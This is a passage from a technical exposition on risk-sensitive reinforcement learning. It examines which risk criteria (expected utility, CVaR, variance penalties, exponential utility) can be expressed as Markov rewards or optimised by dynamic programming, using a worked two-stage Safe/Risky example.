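Why a criterion fails the test determines what would fix it. Expected utility, with the square root of the return as the utility, gives the four policies scores of 2.87 for "Always Safe", 2.83 for "Always Risky", 2.74 for "Risky only after a loss" and 2.96 for "Risky only after a win". The last two have equal visit frequencies but different scores, so again no Markov reward gives this ranking.

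As before, a reward that may depend on the history can express the criterion, and the designer can give it at each step instead of waiting until the end of the run. The reward at each step is the increase in the square root of the running total. A win gives √10, or about 3.16. Safe then gives √14 − √10, or about 0.58, whereas after a loss it gives √4 = 2. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so an agent that maximises their expected sum maximises expected utility. Bowling and colleagues use this construction for utility functions in general. The criterion is still an average over whole runs, and the only obstacle is that it does not split into rewards that ignore the past.

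Skalse and Abate proved a general theorem about this. Take a Markov reward with discounted return G₁, and look for another Markov reward whose return G₂ puts all possible runs in the same order. If the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, the two returns must satisfy

G₁ = b × G₂ + a, for some number a and some positive b

A new Markov reward can therefore stretch or shift the return but cannot bend it. It follows that no Markov reward has a return equal to the exponential, logarithmic, quadratic or power utility of the original return. (The paper gives exponential utility as 1 − exp(αc) with positive α, which falls as the outcome c improves. The exponent should be −αc. The slip does no harm, since the relevant corollary covers every nonzero α.)

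The proof starts with runs that use only two state-action pairs, those with the lowest and highest reward. The return of such a run depends only on the discounted share of time it spends on the higher-reward pair. If γ is at least 0.5, some sequence of the two pairs gives any share between 0 and 1, much as binary digits can represent any number in that range. These runs therefore cover every possible value of G₁. Both returns change in proportion to the share, so G₂ is a straight-line function of G₁ on these runs. Any other run has the same G₁ as one of these runs and must therefore have the same G₂, so the straight line holds for all runs. Skalse and Abate finish with a more geometric argument that considers all the pairs at once, but the two extreme pairs are enough.

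The paper leaves open whether its condition on γ is necessary, but an example with γ = 0.1 shows that some lower limit is needed. Suppose one reward function gives 0, 5 or 10 for three actions, and another gives 0, 6 or 10 for the same actions. At the first step where two runs differ, their rewards differ by at least 4. Later rewards, discounted back to that step, can change the comparison by at most about 1.1, so both reward functions put all runs in the same order. Yet no affine function maps 0, 5 and 10 to 0, 6 and 10. This hardly matters in practice, where γ is typically 0.9 or more.

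A more important limit is that the theorem covers every conceivable sequence of states and actions, including those that the environment rules out. In a tree-shaped environment, only one path leads to each state, so the state identifies the whole history and a Markov reward can reproduce any transformation of the return. Splitting the choice state into "choice after a loss" and "choice after a win" turns the two-stage problem into such a tree and makes the square-root payments above Markov.

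Skalse and Abate consider this a weak solution because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment to write the reward, and the same reward would no longer produce the same behaviour elsewhere. Abel and colleagues similarly prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. The objection is strong for a robot in an unfamiliar building, but weaker when the state lacks only a number the agent can track itself, such as the reward so far.

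### Criteria that are not averages at all

Neither CVaR nor the variance penalty is the average of any function of the run, so even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot reproduce either.

The axiom of independence can show that a reward function cannot express a criterion. Suppose the criterion is the average of some function f, and compare two lotteries (sets of outcomes with probabilities), A and B. If each is mixed half-and-half with a third lottery, C, the average of f over each mixture is half the average for the original lottery plus half the average for C. C adds the same amount to both, so the mixtures must rank in the same order as A and B. If the criterion reverses that order, no such f exists.

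The return distribution of "Always Safe" is a mixture of a sure 4 and a sure 14. "Risky only after a loss" has the same mixture, except that an even chance of 0 or 12 replaces the sure 4.

| Criterion | Sure 4 | 0 or 12 | Sure 4, mixed with 14 | 0 or 12, mixed with 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, a = ½ | 4 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| VaR, a = 0.3 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 4 | 2.4 | 6.5 | 6.6 |
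| Dual power, n = 2 | 4 | 3 | 6.5 | 7.25 |
| Exponential utility, L = 0.2 | 4 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Before mixing, the sure 4 scores higher than the gamble under every criterion here. After mixing, the gamble scores higher under all of them except exponential utility, which is an average and so must preserve the order. Under CVaR, the worst half of the unmixed gamble contains only the 0. After mixing, the 14s fill the upper half of the distribution, so the worst half also includes the 12 and the gamble scores much higher.

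The table shows only a narrow reversal for the variance penalty, but wider ones are easy to find. With k = 0.1, a sure 2.6 scores 2.6 and an even chance of 0 or 10 scores 2.5. Mixing each half-and-half with a sure 10 changes the scores to about 4.9 and 5.6. The variance of a half-and-half mixture is the average of the two variances plus a quarter of the squared distance between the two means. Mixing therefore adds more variance to the sure 2.6, which is 7.4 away from 10, than to the gamble, whose mean is 5 away. Similar examples exist for every positive k, because rescaling the amounts has the same effect as changing k.

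The contradiction also appears in the two-stage problem. Under CVaR at ½, "Always Safe" and "Risky only after a win" both score 4. These policies differ only after a win, so a reward that reproduced the ranking would have to make Safe and Risky equally good there. But "Risky only after a loss" scores 6 and "Always Risky" scores 5, and these also differ only after a win, so the reward would have to make Safe better there. No reward can do both, even if it depends on the full history. The variance penalty leads to a similar contradiction at k = 0.12. "Always Safe" (6.00) beats "Risky only after a loss" (5.92), so Safe would have to be better after a loss, but "Always Risky" (3.68) beats "Risky only after a win" (3.52), so Risky would have to be better after a loss.

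Subramani and colleagues draw the same distinction when they compare formalisms. Some objectives average a nonlinear function of the return, some average an arbitrary function of the whole run, and some apply an arbitrary function to the entire distribution of runs. CVaR and the variance penalty need the third kind. They suspect that none of the most expressive formalisms is tractable to optimise in general.

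Designers often maximise one expected reward while requiring another, such as a safety score, to stay above a minimum. Bowling and colleagues show that this kind of hard constraint can also violate independence. In their example, one lottery meets the minimum and another, with a higher main reward, does not, so the first is preferable. When each is mixed with a third lottery whose safety score is well above the minimum, both mixtures meet it, and the mixture containing the second lottery becomes preferable because its main reward is higher.

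### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues call their result about the five axioms the Markov Reward Theorem. It concerns a person's preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite sequence of transitions, each consisting of an observation and an action.

1. Completeness: for any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
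3. Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
4. Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. Temporal indifference: putting a transition t in front of both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

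The fifth axiom mentions strength of preference, which the paper defines using mixtures. When γ(t) = 1, the axiom requires an even chance of "t, then A" or "B" to be as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or "A". The transition t is equally likely in both cases, and the person must not care whether it precedes A or B.

According to the theorem, preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u, a Markov reward r and a discount γ(t) such that the average of u ranks the lotteries correctly and, for every transition t and history h,

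u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function whose average ranks the lotteries. If we set the utility of the empty history to 0 and define r(t) as the utility of t alone, applying the fifth axiom to h and the empty history gives the equation. Bowling and colleagues have formalised the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Because the discount may vary between transitions, such a reward can do more than the fixed-discount rewards considered so far. If the discount after a win differs from the discount after a loss, "Risky only after a loss" and "Risky only after a win" no longer have to tie. For exponential utility, this solves the whole problem. Suppose that rewards are nonnegative and the return is undiscounted. If a transition pays x and the rest of the run pays y, then

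1 − exp(−L(x + y)) = [1 − exp(−Lx)] + exp(−Lx) × [1 − exp(−Ly)]

This has the form the theorem requires, with a reward of 1 − exp(−Lx) and a discount of exp(−Lx). In the two-stage problem with L = 0.2, a win gives a reward of 0.86 and multiplies later rewards by 0.14, while a loss gives none and leaves later rewards at full value. "Always Safe" then has an expected return of 0.745, which corresponds to the certain amount of 6.8 in the table. Skalse and Abate's negative result for exponential utility therefore depends on their assumption of a fixed discount.

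*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (2025) uses the same structure in another form. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so an algorithm that optimises the expected product of rewards can also handle risk-averse problems with additive rewards. Abel and Ho list risk-sensitive goals as more expressive than Markov rewards but still compatible with dynamic programming, and cite Howard and Matheson. That description fits exponential utility, which Howard and Matheson studied, much better than it fits CVaR.

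A reward function with a varying discount still cannot express a criterion under which an earlier event changes which option is better, because multiplying the values of both options by the same nonnegative number cannot reverse their order. Under the square-root criterion, it is best to play Safe after a loss and Risky after a win. If the aim is to reach a total of at least 12, it is best to play Risky after a loss and Safe after a win. Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the first four axioms and with discounts above 1 allowed, the fifth axiom is equivalent to requiring that putting the same transition in front of two lotteries never changes their order.

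| Criterion | Average of a function of the whole run | Markov reward with a fixed discount | Markov reward with a varying discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Exponential utility (undiscounted return, nonnegative rewards) | yes | no | yes |
| Square root of the return | yes | no | no |
| Probability of reaching a threshold | yes | no | no |
| VaR, CVaR and the variance penalty | no | no | no |

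Bowling and colleagues illustrate risk with an example in which an agent receives a random reward of 0 or 1, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. A policy's score is its mean total reward minus k times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so it scores 1.5 − k/4. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1 and is better when k is above 2. They attribute the lack of a suitable Markov reward to a violation of their fifth axiom, which a larger state would remove.

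The fifth axiom fails here in the undiscounted case. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, one with reward 0 and the other with reward 1, and a transition t with reward 1 is placed before one of them. The total is always 1 if t precedes the continuation with reward 0, and either 0 or 2 if it precedes the other. The means are equal but the variances differ, so the person is not indifferent between the two placements.

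But independence fails in the same example. A sure total of 2 scores higher than a sure total of 1. Mixing each half-and-half with a sure total of 1 changes the scores to 1.5 − k/4 and 1, which reverses the order when k is above 2. This threshold is the same as before because the agent faces the same choice. When the first reward is 1, it chooses between totals of 2 and 1, and the total of 1 from the other half of the runs serves as the third lottery. Preferring to cancel out the first reward therefore violates independence.

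In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point to the independence axiom, but they overstate what it rules out when they write that it rejects risk-sensitive objectives. Exponential and square-root utilities are both risk-averse, and both satisfy the axiom.

### Whether violating independence is irrational

One response to these results is that nothing of value has been lost, because preferences that violate independence are irrational. Bowling and colleagues illustrate the axiom's appeal with a choice between two identical coins, made by someone who prefers an apple to a banana. The first coin gives an apple on heads, the second gives a banana on heads, and both give chocolate on tails. It would be odd to pick the second coin, since tails gives the same result either way and the apple is better on heads.

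There is also the practical argument that an agent with such preferences may abandon its own plans. Before the opening draw, the best plan under CVaR at ½ is to gamble only after a loss, which scores 6. Suppose the draw is a loss and the agent applies the same criterion to what remains. The sure 4 scores 4 and the gamble scores 0, so the agent plays Safe. After a win it also plays Safe. It therefore follows "Always Safe", which scores 4, although by its initial standard it should have been willing to give up almost 2 in every run to be held to the original plan. *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021) calls this way of reapplying CVaR the "fixed" approach and notes that it can be inconsistent over time, because the outcomes that define the tail change from one stage to the next.

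The inconsistency is avoidable. The same paper describes a "precommitted" approach, which applies CVaR once to the whole return, as seen from the start, and changes the level a as chance events occur. In the two-stage problem, the worst half of the runs under the best plan are exactly the runs that begin with a loss. The level therefore rises to 1 after a loss, where the agent maximises the mean and gambles, and falls to 0 after a win, where it guards against the worst case and plays Safe. A person may find it hard to stick to such a plan, but a designer can build it into the software. The argument shows that the agent needs a commitment, but it doesn't show that the criterion is irrational.

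Critics of independence usually appeal to the paradox that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second pair of options differs from the first only in that an 89% chance of a million becomes an 89% chance of nothing in both options, so independence requires the same choice in both cases. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence that how people behave is distinct from the goals they would express. That is a fair answer to the claim that people's choices refute the axiom, but it does not show that a designer's goals have to obey it.

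A designer can learn more by asking what causes a particular reversal. Under CVaR at ½, gambling after a loss becomes attractive only because other runs end at 14. If there is only one run and it has begun with a loss, it is hard to see why a win that did not happen should make the gamble more acceptable. But in a large fleet of robots, the wins are the real results of other robots, and it at least makes sense to care about the average result of the worse-off half. A designer who only wants protection against disasters probably does not need to violate independence, since a utility function that falls steeply for very bad totals also gives that protection.

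Which kinds of randomness the independence axiom should cover is also partly a modelling choice. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) applies the axiom only to randomness in the environment and exempts the agent's own randomisation. An agent can then prefer to vary its actions, as many learning algorithms encourage it to do, without violating the axiom. CVaR still violates it in the two-stage problem, because the mixing there comes from the opening draw, which is part of the environment.

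The other response is that the criterion is fine but the state was described too coarsely. If the state includes the running total, "Risky only after a loss" becomes a Markov policy. For curved utilities, adding the total fully answers the problem when returns are undiscounted. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), which works with states of this kind, proves that preferences satisfying the first four axioms also satisfy the fifth if and only if the utility function is indifferent to discounting. This condition always holds when there is no discounting.

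For CVaR and the variance penalty, a larger state solves only part of the problem. With the larger state, a reward of 1 for playing Risky after a loss or Safe after a win makes "Risky only after a loss" the single best policy. But no reward on that state reproduces the CVaR scores of 4, 5, 6 and 4, because the contradiction described earlier holds even for rewards that depend on the entire history. The designer also has to find the best policy another way before writing down the reward of 1. Planning methods for VaR and CVaR therefore work with the criterion directly and, as Hau and colleagues note, usually track the running total as an extra variable.

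## Criteria that can be optimised one step at a time

Planning means finding the best policy when the designer knows the problem's probabilities and rewards. Comparing every policy is rarely practical. A problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, but dynamic programming finds the one with the highest mean total reward by computing 200 numbers, one for each action in each state at each step. Some risk-averse criteria can be optimised this way, but others cannot.

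### Backward planning for the mean

Dynamic programming starts from the last decision. Write Vₜ(s) for the highest expected return obtainable from state s at step t onwards, and p(s′ | s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Without discounting, the Bellman equation is

Vₜ(s) = maximum over a of { R(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) × Vₜ₊₁(s′) }

where the sum runs over the possible next states. In the two-stage problem, Safe is worth 4 in the choice state and Risky is worth 6, so the choice state is worth 6. The loss state is then worth 0 + 6 = 6, the win state 10 + 6 = 16, and the start 11.

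This calculation selects Risky before accounting for how a run reaches the choice state. That is safe for the mean for two reasons. The value of each later state enters the average with a nonnegative weight, so improving one of these values can never make the whole plan worse. The rewards collected earlier also add the same amount to both options. At least one of these conditions fails for many other criteria.

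### Variance is easy to evaluate and hard to optimise

Scoring a fixed policy is a much easier task than finding the best one. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave a recursive formula for the variance of a fixed policy's return:

variance from s = γ² × (average variance from the next state) + variance of (reward + γ × mean return from the next state)

The formula works because the second moment, E[G²], can also be computed recursively. If the return is G = R + γG′, where G′ is the return from the next state, then its square is R² + 2γRG′ + γ²G′². The mean and second moment from each next state are therefore enough to compute both one step earlier, and the variance is the second moment minus the squared mean.

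The two-stage problem has no discounting, and the formula splits each variance into a part from the gamble and a part from the gap between the two opening branches. For example, after a loss, Risky has a mean total of 6 and a variance of 36.

| Policy | Average variance of the last stage | Mean total after a loss, after a win | Variance between these means | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
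| Always Safe | 0 | 4, 14 | 25 | 25 |
| Always Risky | 36 | 6, 16 | 25 | 61 |
| Risky only after a loss | 18 | 6, 14 | 16 | 34 |
| Risky only after a win | 18 | 4, 16 | 36 | 54 |

The variance between the means depends on what the agent does in both branches, so a planner cannot choose actions in one branch without considering the other. Sobel gives a simpler example with two states and γ = 0.5. State 2 gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and state 1 gives no reward. One policy moves from state 1 to state 2 at once, and another stays in state 1 forever. Under both policies, the return has zero variance from either starting state. If an agent in state 1 first takes an action that moves it to state 2 with probability ½ and otherwise leaves it where it is, the variance becomes 1/16 when it then follows the first policy and 1/4 when it follows the second. Two policies with equal variance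 can therefore have different variances once the same action precedes them.

Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, ask whether a finite-horizon problem has a policy whose total reward has a mean of at least m and a variance of at most v. This question is NP-hard if the policy may use the running total or the full history, so no polynomial-time algorithm can answer it unless P = NP. If the policy may use only the current state and the time, the question is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even when all the numbers involved are small. Both results hold with or without randomised policies.

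The proof of the first result uses the puzzle of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums. Half of all runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the other half, the agent goes through the list and either gains or loses each number. The variance is zero only if every run totals 0, so finding a zero-variance policy means balancing the gains and losses exactly, which solves the puzzle. The question is therefore hard even for v = 0. The same construction works for the variance penalty. If the long runs total S, the score is S/2 − kS²/4, which is highest at S = 1/k. Deciding whether some choice of gains and losses adds up to exactly 1/k is just as hard.

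These results are less discouraging if the rewards are small integers. For integer rewards, Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an exact algorithm for deciding whether a history-dependent, randomised policy can have a mean of exactly m and a variance of at most v. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the largest reward, but not in its number of digits. For the original question, which asks for a mean of at least m, they give only an approximation, with tolerances that the designer chooses.

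They also warn that an agent that gets unexpectedly large rewards early may seek losses later to keep the variance down. With k = 0.2, an agent that always plays Safe in the two-stage problem scores 9 − 0.2 × 25 = 4. If it could throw away 5 after every win, its totals would be 4 and 9, and its score would rise to 6.5 − 0.2 × 6.25 = 5.25.

The variance of individual rewards around their long-run average, which Xia penalises in the wind-power problem, is easier to handle. The obstacle is that the penalty at each step depends on the policy's own average. Xia and Ma (2023), in *Global Algorithms for Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, replace that average with a trial value, which turns the penalty into an ordinary Markov reward, and then search over trial values. Their algorithm finds the best policy overall, whereas Xia's earlier one could stop at a locally best policy.

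### The criteria that backward planning can handle

Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel argued in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming* (2008) that relying on Bellman's principle determines how risk can enter the objective. In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (2023), Marthe, Garivier and Vernade found exactly which criteria can be optimised one step at a time in finite-horizon problems without discounting.

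Marthe and colleagues imagine an ideal planner that stores the full return distribution of every action in every state. Working backwards, the planner keeps the distribution with the best score in each state and discards the others. A criterion is "Bellman optimizable" if this procedure gives the best achievable score from every state, in every Markov decision process. Since the planner stores the distributions exactly, any failure is due to the criterion, not approximation error. They prove that such a criterion must satisfy independence and a translation property, meaning that adding the same sure amount to two lotteries does not reverse their order.

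Each condition is necessary, because without it one can construct a small problem in which the planner fails. For independence, the problem begins with a chance event that leads either to a choice between lotteries A and B or to a third lottery, C. The planner compares A and B by themselves and keeps the better one, say A. But from the start, the agent faces a mixture of the chosen lottery and C, and if mixing reverses the order, the agent should have taken B. CVaR at ½ causes this failure in the two-stage problem, where the planner keeps Safe after a loss.

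For translation, the agent first receives a sure amount c and then chooses between A and B. The planner compares A and B without c, so it fails if adding c reverses their order. If utility is the square root of the return, Safe, a sure 4, has a utility of 2, and Risky, a gamble on 0 or 12, averages 1.73, so the planner keeps Safe. But if every run begins with a sure 10, Risky is better, because it averages 3.93 while Safe gives √14, or 3.74.

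The main theorem is that the mean and exponential utility, along with rescalings that preserve their rankings, are the only continuous criteria the planner can optimise. A criterion is continuous if slightly shifting the outcomes changes its score only slightly. VaR is not continuous, but the planner still can't optimise it because it violates independence. The probability of reaching a threshold is also not continuous, and it violates translation because an earlier win can change which option is better.

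The proof shows where the exponential comes from. Independence and continuity together imply that the criterion is the average of some utility function f, by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Now take an even chance of 0 or h, and let φ(h) be the sure amount that is exactly as good. By the translation property, the two must remain equally good after adding any amount x:

½ f(x) + ½ f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h))

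Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 gives

f″(x) = 4φ″(0) × f′(x)

The ratio of f″ to f′ is therefore the same at every x. If the ratio is zero, f is a straight line and the criterion is the mean. Otherwise f is an exponential, up to scaling and an added constant. Economists measure absolute risk aversion by −f″/f′, so exponential utility is also called constant absolute risk aversion. For u(x) = −exp(−Lx), −u″/u′ equals L.

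Learning whole distributions therefore does not enlarge the set of criteria that step-by-step planning can optimise exactly. However, the theorem applies only to planners that choose actions based on the problem's original state. Adding the running total of rewards to the state avoids the theorem's limit but makes the problem much larger.

### The exponential Bellman equation

Planning with exponential utility goes back to Howard and Matheson's *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972). Let Qₜ(s, a) be the best achievable score, expressed as a certain amount, if the agent takes action a in state s at step t. With a random reward R, independent of the next state, the Bellman equation becomes

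Qₜ(s, a) = −(1/L) × log E[exp(−LR)] − (1/L) × log Σ p(s′ | s, a) × exp(−L × max Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′))

where the maximum is over the next action a′. The first term is the certain amount that is as good as the immediate reward, and the second does the same for the rest of the run. They separate because the exponential of a sum is a product, exp(−L(R + G′)) = exp(−LR) × exp(−LG′). This is also why an earlier win never changes the agent's choice.

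In the choice state, Safe has a score of 4. With L = 0.2, Risky scores

−5 × log(½ + ½ × exp(−2.4)) ≈ 3.0

so the agent plays Safe and the choice state is worth 4. The loss state is then worth 4 and the win state 14. Applying the formula once more to an even chance of 4 or 14 gives 6.8, the score of "Always Safe" under this criterion. With L = 0.1, Risky scores 4.3 and the agent gambles.

The best action switches from Risky to Safe at L ≈ 0.12, where the averages of exp(−LG) for the two actions are equal. With y = exp(−4L), this condition becomes 2y = 1 + y³, whose solution between 0 and 1 is y = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618. The opening draw does not affect the switching point. More generally, *Risk-averse Total-reward MDPs with ERM and EVaR* (2024) notes that under exponential utility over a finite horizon, some deterministic Markov policy is always optimal, even among policies that randomise and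 depend on the full history.

The method also extends to EVaR, even though EVaR violates independence. A planner can solve the exponential problem for many values of L and keep the policy with the highest EVaR. In their later paper on entropic risk, Marthe and colleagues give the running time for a single L as proportional to the number of actions, the number of steps and the square of the number of states. Their method of computing all the best policies avoids most of the repeated work.

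### What discounting changes

With a discount factor γ, the return is R + γG′, and the exponential splits into exp(−LR) × exp(−γLG′). The coefficient for the rest of the run is γL, then γ²L one step later, and so on, so a single Bellman equation with a fixed L no longer describes the problem.

Chung and Sobel's 1987 solution is to let the coefficient change, using γᵗL for the decision t steps from the start. According to Thoppe, Naskar and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility*, the best policy can still be Markov, but it may have to depend on the time as well as the state. (Marthe and colleagues' 2023 paper describes the method with a coefficient that grows over time, which appears to be a slip.)

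Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between Safe and Risky, with γ = 0.9 and L = 0.2. Its coefficient is 0.2 at the first choice, 0.13 at the fifth and 0.118 at the sixth. The agent plays Safe five times and Risky from then on, although the options never change. If it replanned at the sixth choice with L reset to 0.2, it would play Safe five more times. A designer who wants steady caution should probably avoid combining exponential utility with heavy discounting.

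An infinite horizon adds a practical problem because there is no last step to work back from. The best policy may stop changing after finitely many steps, but Thoppe and colleagues note that the number of steps is generally unknown. Some existing methods switch to the policy with the highest mean after a chosen step, which ignores any remaining risk aversion.

In 1975 Porteus proposed keeping L fixed at every step of the recursion instead. This produces a single equation whose solution gives a policy that does not depend on time, and an agent using that policy would play Safe every time the choice is repeated. Thoppe and colleagues show how cautious such an agent can be with an example in which it can earn 1 per step, but each time risks a 1% chance of entering a state where it loses 10 per step forever. With γ = 0.9, an agent that maximises the mean takes the risk, because doing so is worth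 0.92 and never doing so is worth 0. With their risk parameter at 0.1, the risky action has a value of about −48 under the fixed-coefficient equation, so the agent refuses it.

But Porteus's equation defines a different criterion from exponential utility. Thoppe and colleagues prove that a time-independent policy's score under this criterion is never higher than its true exponential-utility score. They also show that the best policy under Porteus's criterion need not be the best under exponential utility, even among time-independent policies.

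### Time consistency and nested risk

The agent that replans at the sixth choice and the CVaR agent that abandons its plan after a loss both lack time consistency. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) gives the standard definition of this property. Suppose two plans have the same immediate result, and an agent judges the first to be at least as good as the second in every situation that may come next. If the agent's judgments are time consistent, it must also judge the first plan to be at least as good now.

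CVaR at ½ fails this test when the agent reapplies it at each stage. After either opening draw, "Always Safe" scores at least as well as "Risky only after a loss", but before the draw it scores 4, compared with 6 for the other policy.

Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, restored consistency by building the criterion out of one-step assessments. Under some general conditions, any time-consistent way of measuring risk has a nested form, in which the assessment at each step applies to the immediate reward plus the assessment from the next step. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) notes that applied work commonly goes in the opposite direction, choosing a one-step measure ρ first and letting it define the nested criterion. The Bellman equation is then

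Vₜ(s) = maximum over a of ρ(reward + Vₜ₊₁(next state))

Ruszczyński derived equations of this kind for finite-horizon and discounted infinite-horizon problems, and gave algorithms for solving them. The agent needs no memory beyond the current state, and replanning midway does not change its policy.

If ρ is CVaR at ½, Risky scores 0 in the choice state and Safe scores 4, so the agent plays Safe. At the start, it therefore faces an even chance of 4 or 14, whose CVaR at ½ is 4. The nested criterion selects "Always Safe", whose static CVaR is 4, although 6 is possible. "Risky only after a loss" has a nested score of 0 because the criterion counts only the worse half of the opening draw and then only the worse half of the gamble.

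This compounding can become extreme in longer problems. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin ten times and earns 2 for each head. Its mean return is 10 and its static CVaR at ½ is about 7.5, but its nested CVaR at ½ is 0, the return when all ten tosses are tails, which has probability 1 in 1,024. A milder level at each step would raise the nested value, but no simple conversion makes it match the static one. For example, 0.933 is roughly the tenth root of ½, but the nested CVaR at 0.933 is about 9.3, well above the static 7.5.

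A nested score also depends on when the agent learns the outcomes. Under "Risky only after a loss", the totals 0, 12, 14 and 14 are equally likely. If a single draw decided the total, the nested CVaR at ½ would be 6, but with two successive draws it is 0, even though the return distribution is the same. *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) adds that the value can depend on the order in which the rewards arrive. A designer therefore can't calculate a nested score from a histogram of results. Marthe and colleagues write in their later paper that nested measures are usually a poor approximation of the static criterion they replace.

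With exponential utility and no discounting, there is no need to choose between the static and nested readings. *Provably Efficient Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight Observation* (2024) shows that the two are equal for a deterministic policy from a fixed starting state, which is why the two-step calculation with L = 0.2 gave the same 6.8 as the direct one.

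### When to use static or nested risk

The main argument for nested risk is that a policy that is optimal at the start remains optimal at every later stage, so the agent has no reason to change its plan. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives this as a primary motivation. This property matters when the designer cannot hold the agent to its original plan, for instance because different operators take over during a long mission and each makes a new assessment.

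However, time consistency does not single out one criterion. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) proves that any policy that no other policy uniformly beats is time consistent under some nested measure. Even "Risky only after a loss" qualifies, if the state records the opening draw. Its nested measure applies CVaR at level ½ to the draw, then uses the levels from the precommitted approach, which are 1 after a loss and 0 after a win. So a designer who chooses nested CVaR at a fixed level needs a reason beyond time consistency.

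Doubt about the probabilities can be a reason to use nested risk. *Dynamic Capital Requirements for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points to the close connection between nested risk and robust dynamic programming, which plans for the worst model in a given set. Under static CVaR at ½, an opponent of "Risky only after a loss" uses its whole allowance for changing the probabilities to make the loss certain, so the gamble stays fair. Under the nested version, the allowance renews at every step, so the opponent can make both the loss and the bad luck in the gamble certain. Planning for such an opponent is sensible if the designer's model could be wrong at every step in ways that depend on the situation, but excessive if the probabilities are reliable.

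Static risk is the better choice when people care about the final total and can commit the agent to a plan. An operator can understand a statement such as "the worst 5% of missions return 40 samples on average" and check it against results, whereas no nested score has such a direct meaning. An autonomous agent running fixed software can easily commit to a plan, so the usual reason to prefer nested risk is that it is easier to compute. In the two-stage problem, optimising nested risk instead of static risk lowers the average over the worse half of runs from 6 to 4.

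## Adding the running total to the state

Adding the running total of rewards to the state makes the policy "Risky only after a loss" Markov. Bäuerle and Ott (2011) used this in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria* to build an exact planning method for CVaR. The survey *Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the idea of enlarging the state back to at least a 1977 paper on expected utility, which called the enlarged state a "summary space".

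### The procedure for CVaR

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula writes the CVaR of a policy as the maximum over b of b − E[max(b − G, 0)]/a. The designer also wants to maximise over policies, and the order of two maximisations makes no difference. It is therefore possible to fix b, find the best policy for that b, and compare different values of b afterwards:

1. Add the running total to the state.
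2. Fix a threshold b.
3. Give no reward during the run and −max(b − G, 0)/a at the end, and find the policy with the highest average by dynamic programming.
4. Add b to this average. Repeat for other thresholds and keep the policy with the highest sum.

Step 3 is an ordinary planning problem because the final reward depends only on the final running total, which is now part of the state. If x is the running total and R the next reward, the Bellman equation is

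Vₜ(s, x) = maximum over actions of E[Vₜ₊₁(next state, x + R)]

and the value at the end is −max(b − x, 0)/a.

In the two-stage problem with a = ½ and b = 12, Safe ends at 4 after a loss. That is 8 short of the threshold, so it scores −8/½ = −16. Risky ends 12 short half the time and reaches the threshold otherwise, so its average score is −12. After a win, Safe ends at 14 and scores 0, while Risky ends at 10 half the time and averages −2. The agent therefore chooses Risky after a loss and Safe after a win. Its average score over both branches is −6, and adding b gives 12 − 6 = 6, the highest CVaR available.

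Other thresholds give other policies:

| b | Best action after a loss | Best action after a win | b plus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Safe | either | 4 |
| 10 | Risky | either | 5 |
| 12 | Risky | Safe | 6 |
| 14 | Risky | Safe | 6 |
| 16 | Risky | Safe | 4 |
| 20 | Risky | Risky | 1 |

The score stays at 4 for every b from 4 to 8 and then rises again. A search that started at b = 5 and stopped when small changes brought no improvement would return a score of 4. Bäuerle and Ott, who work with costs, warn that the function of the threshold is in general not convex, so this can happen in other problems too. Trying a grid of thresholds is safer because the score never rises faster than b, so the grid point just below the best threshold scores at most one grid spacing less than the best.

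The agent only needs to store the difference between b and the running total. Bäuerle and Ott proved that a policy based on the original state and this difference can do as well as any policy that uses the full history.

Fixing b also removes the time inconsistency of CVaR. After a loss, an agent with a threshold of 12 still prefers −12 to −16, so it gambles as planned instead of switching to Safe. For this reason, Bäuerle and Ott suggest that a decision maker could choose b directly instead of a, which makes the outer search unnecessary. That seems sensible when the threshold has a practical meaning, such as a debt that the agent's earnings have to cover.

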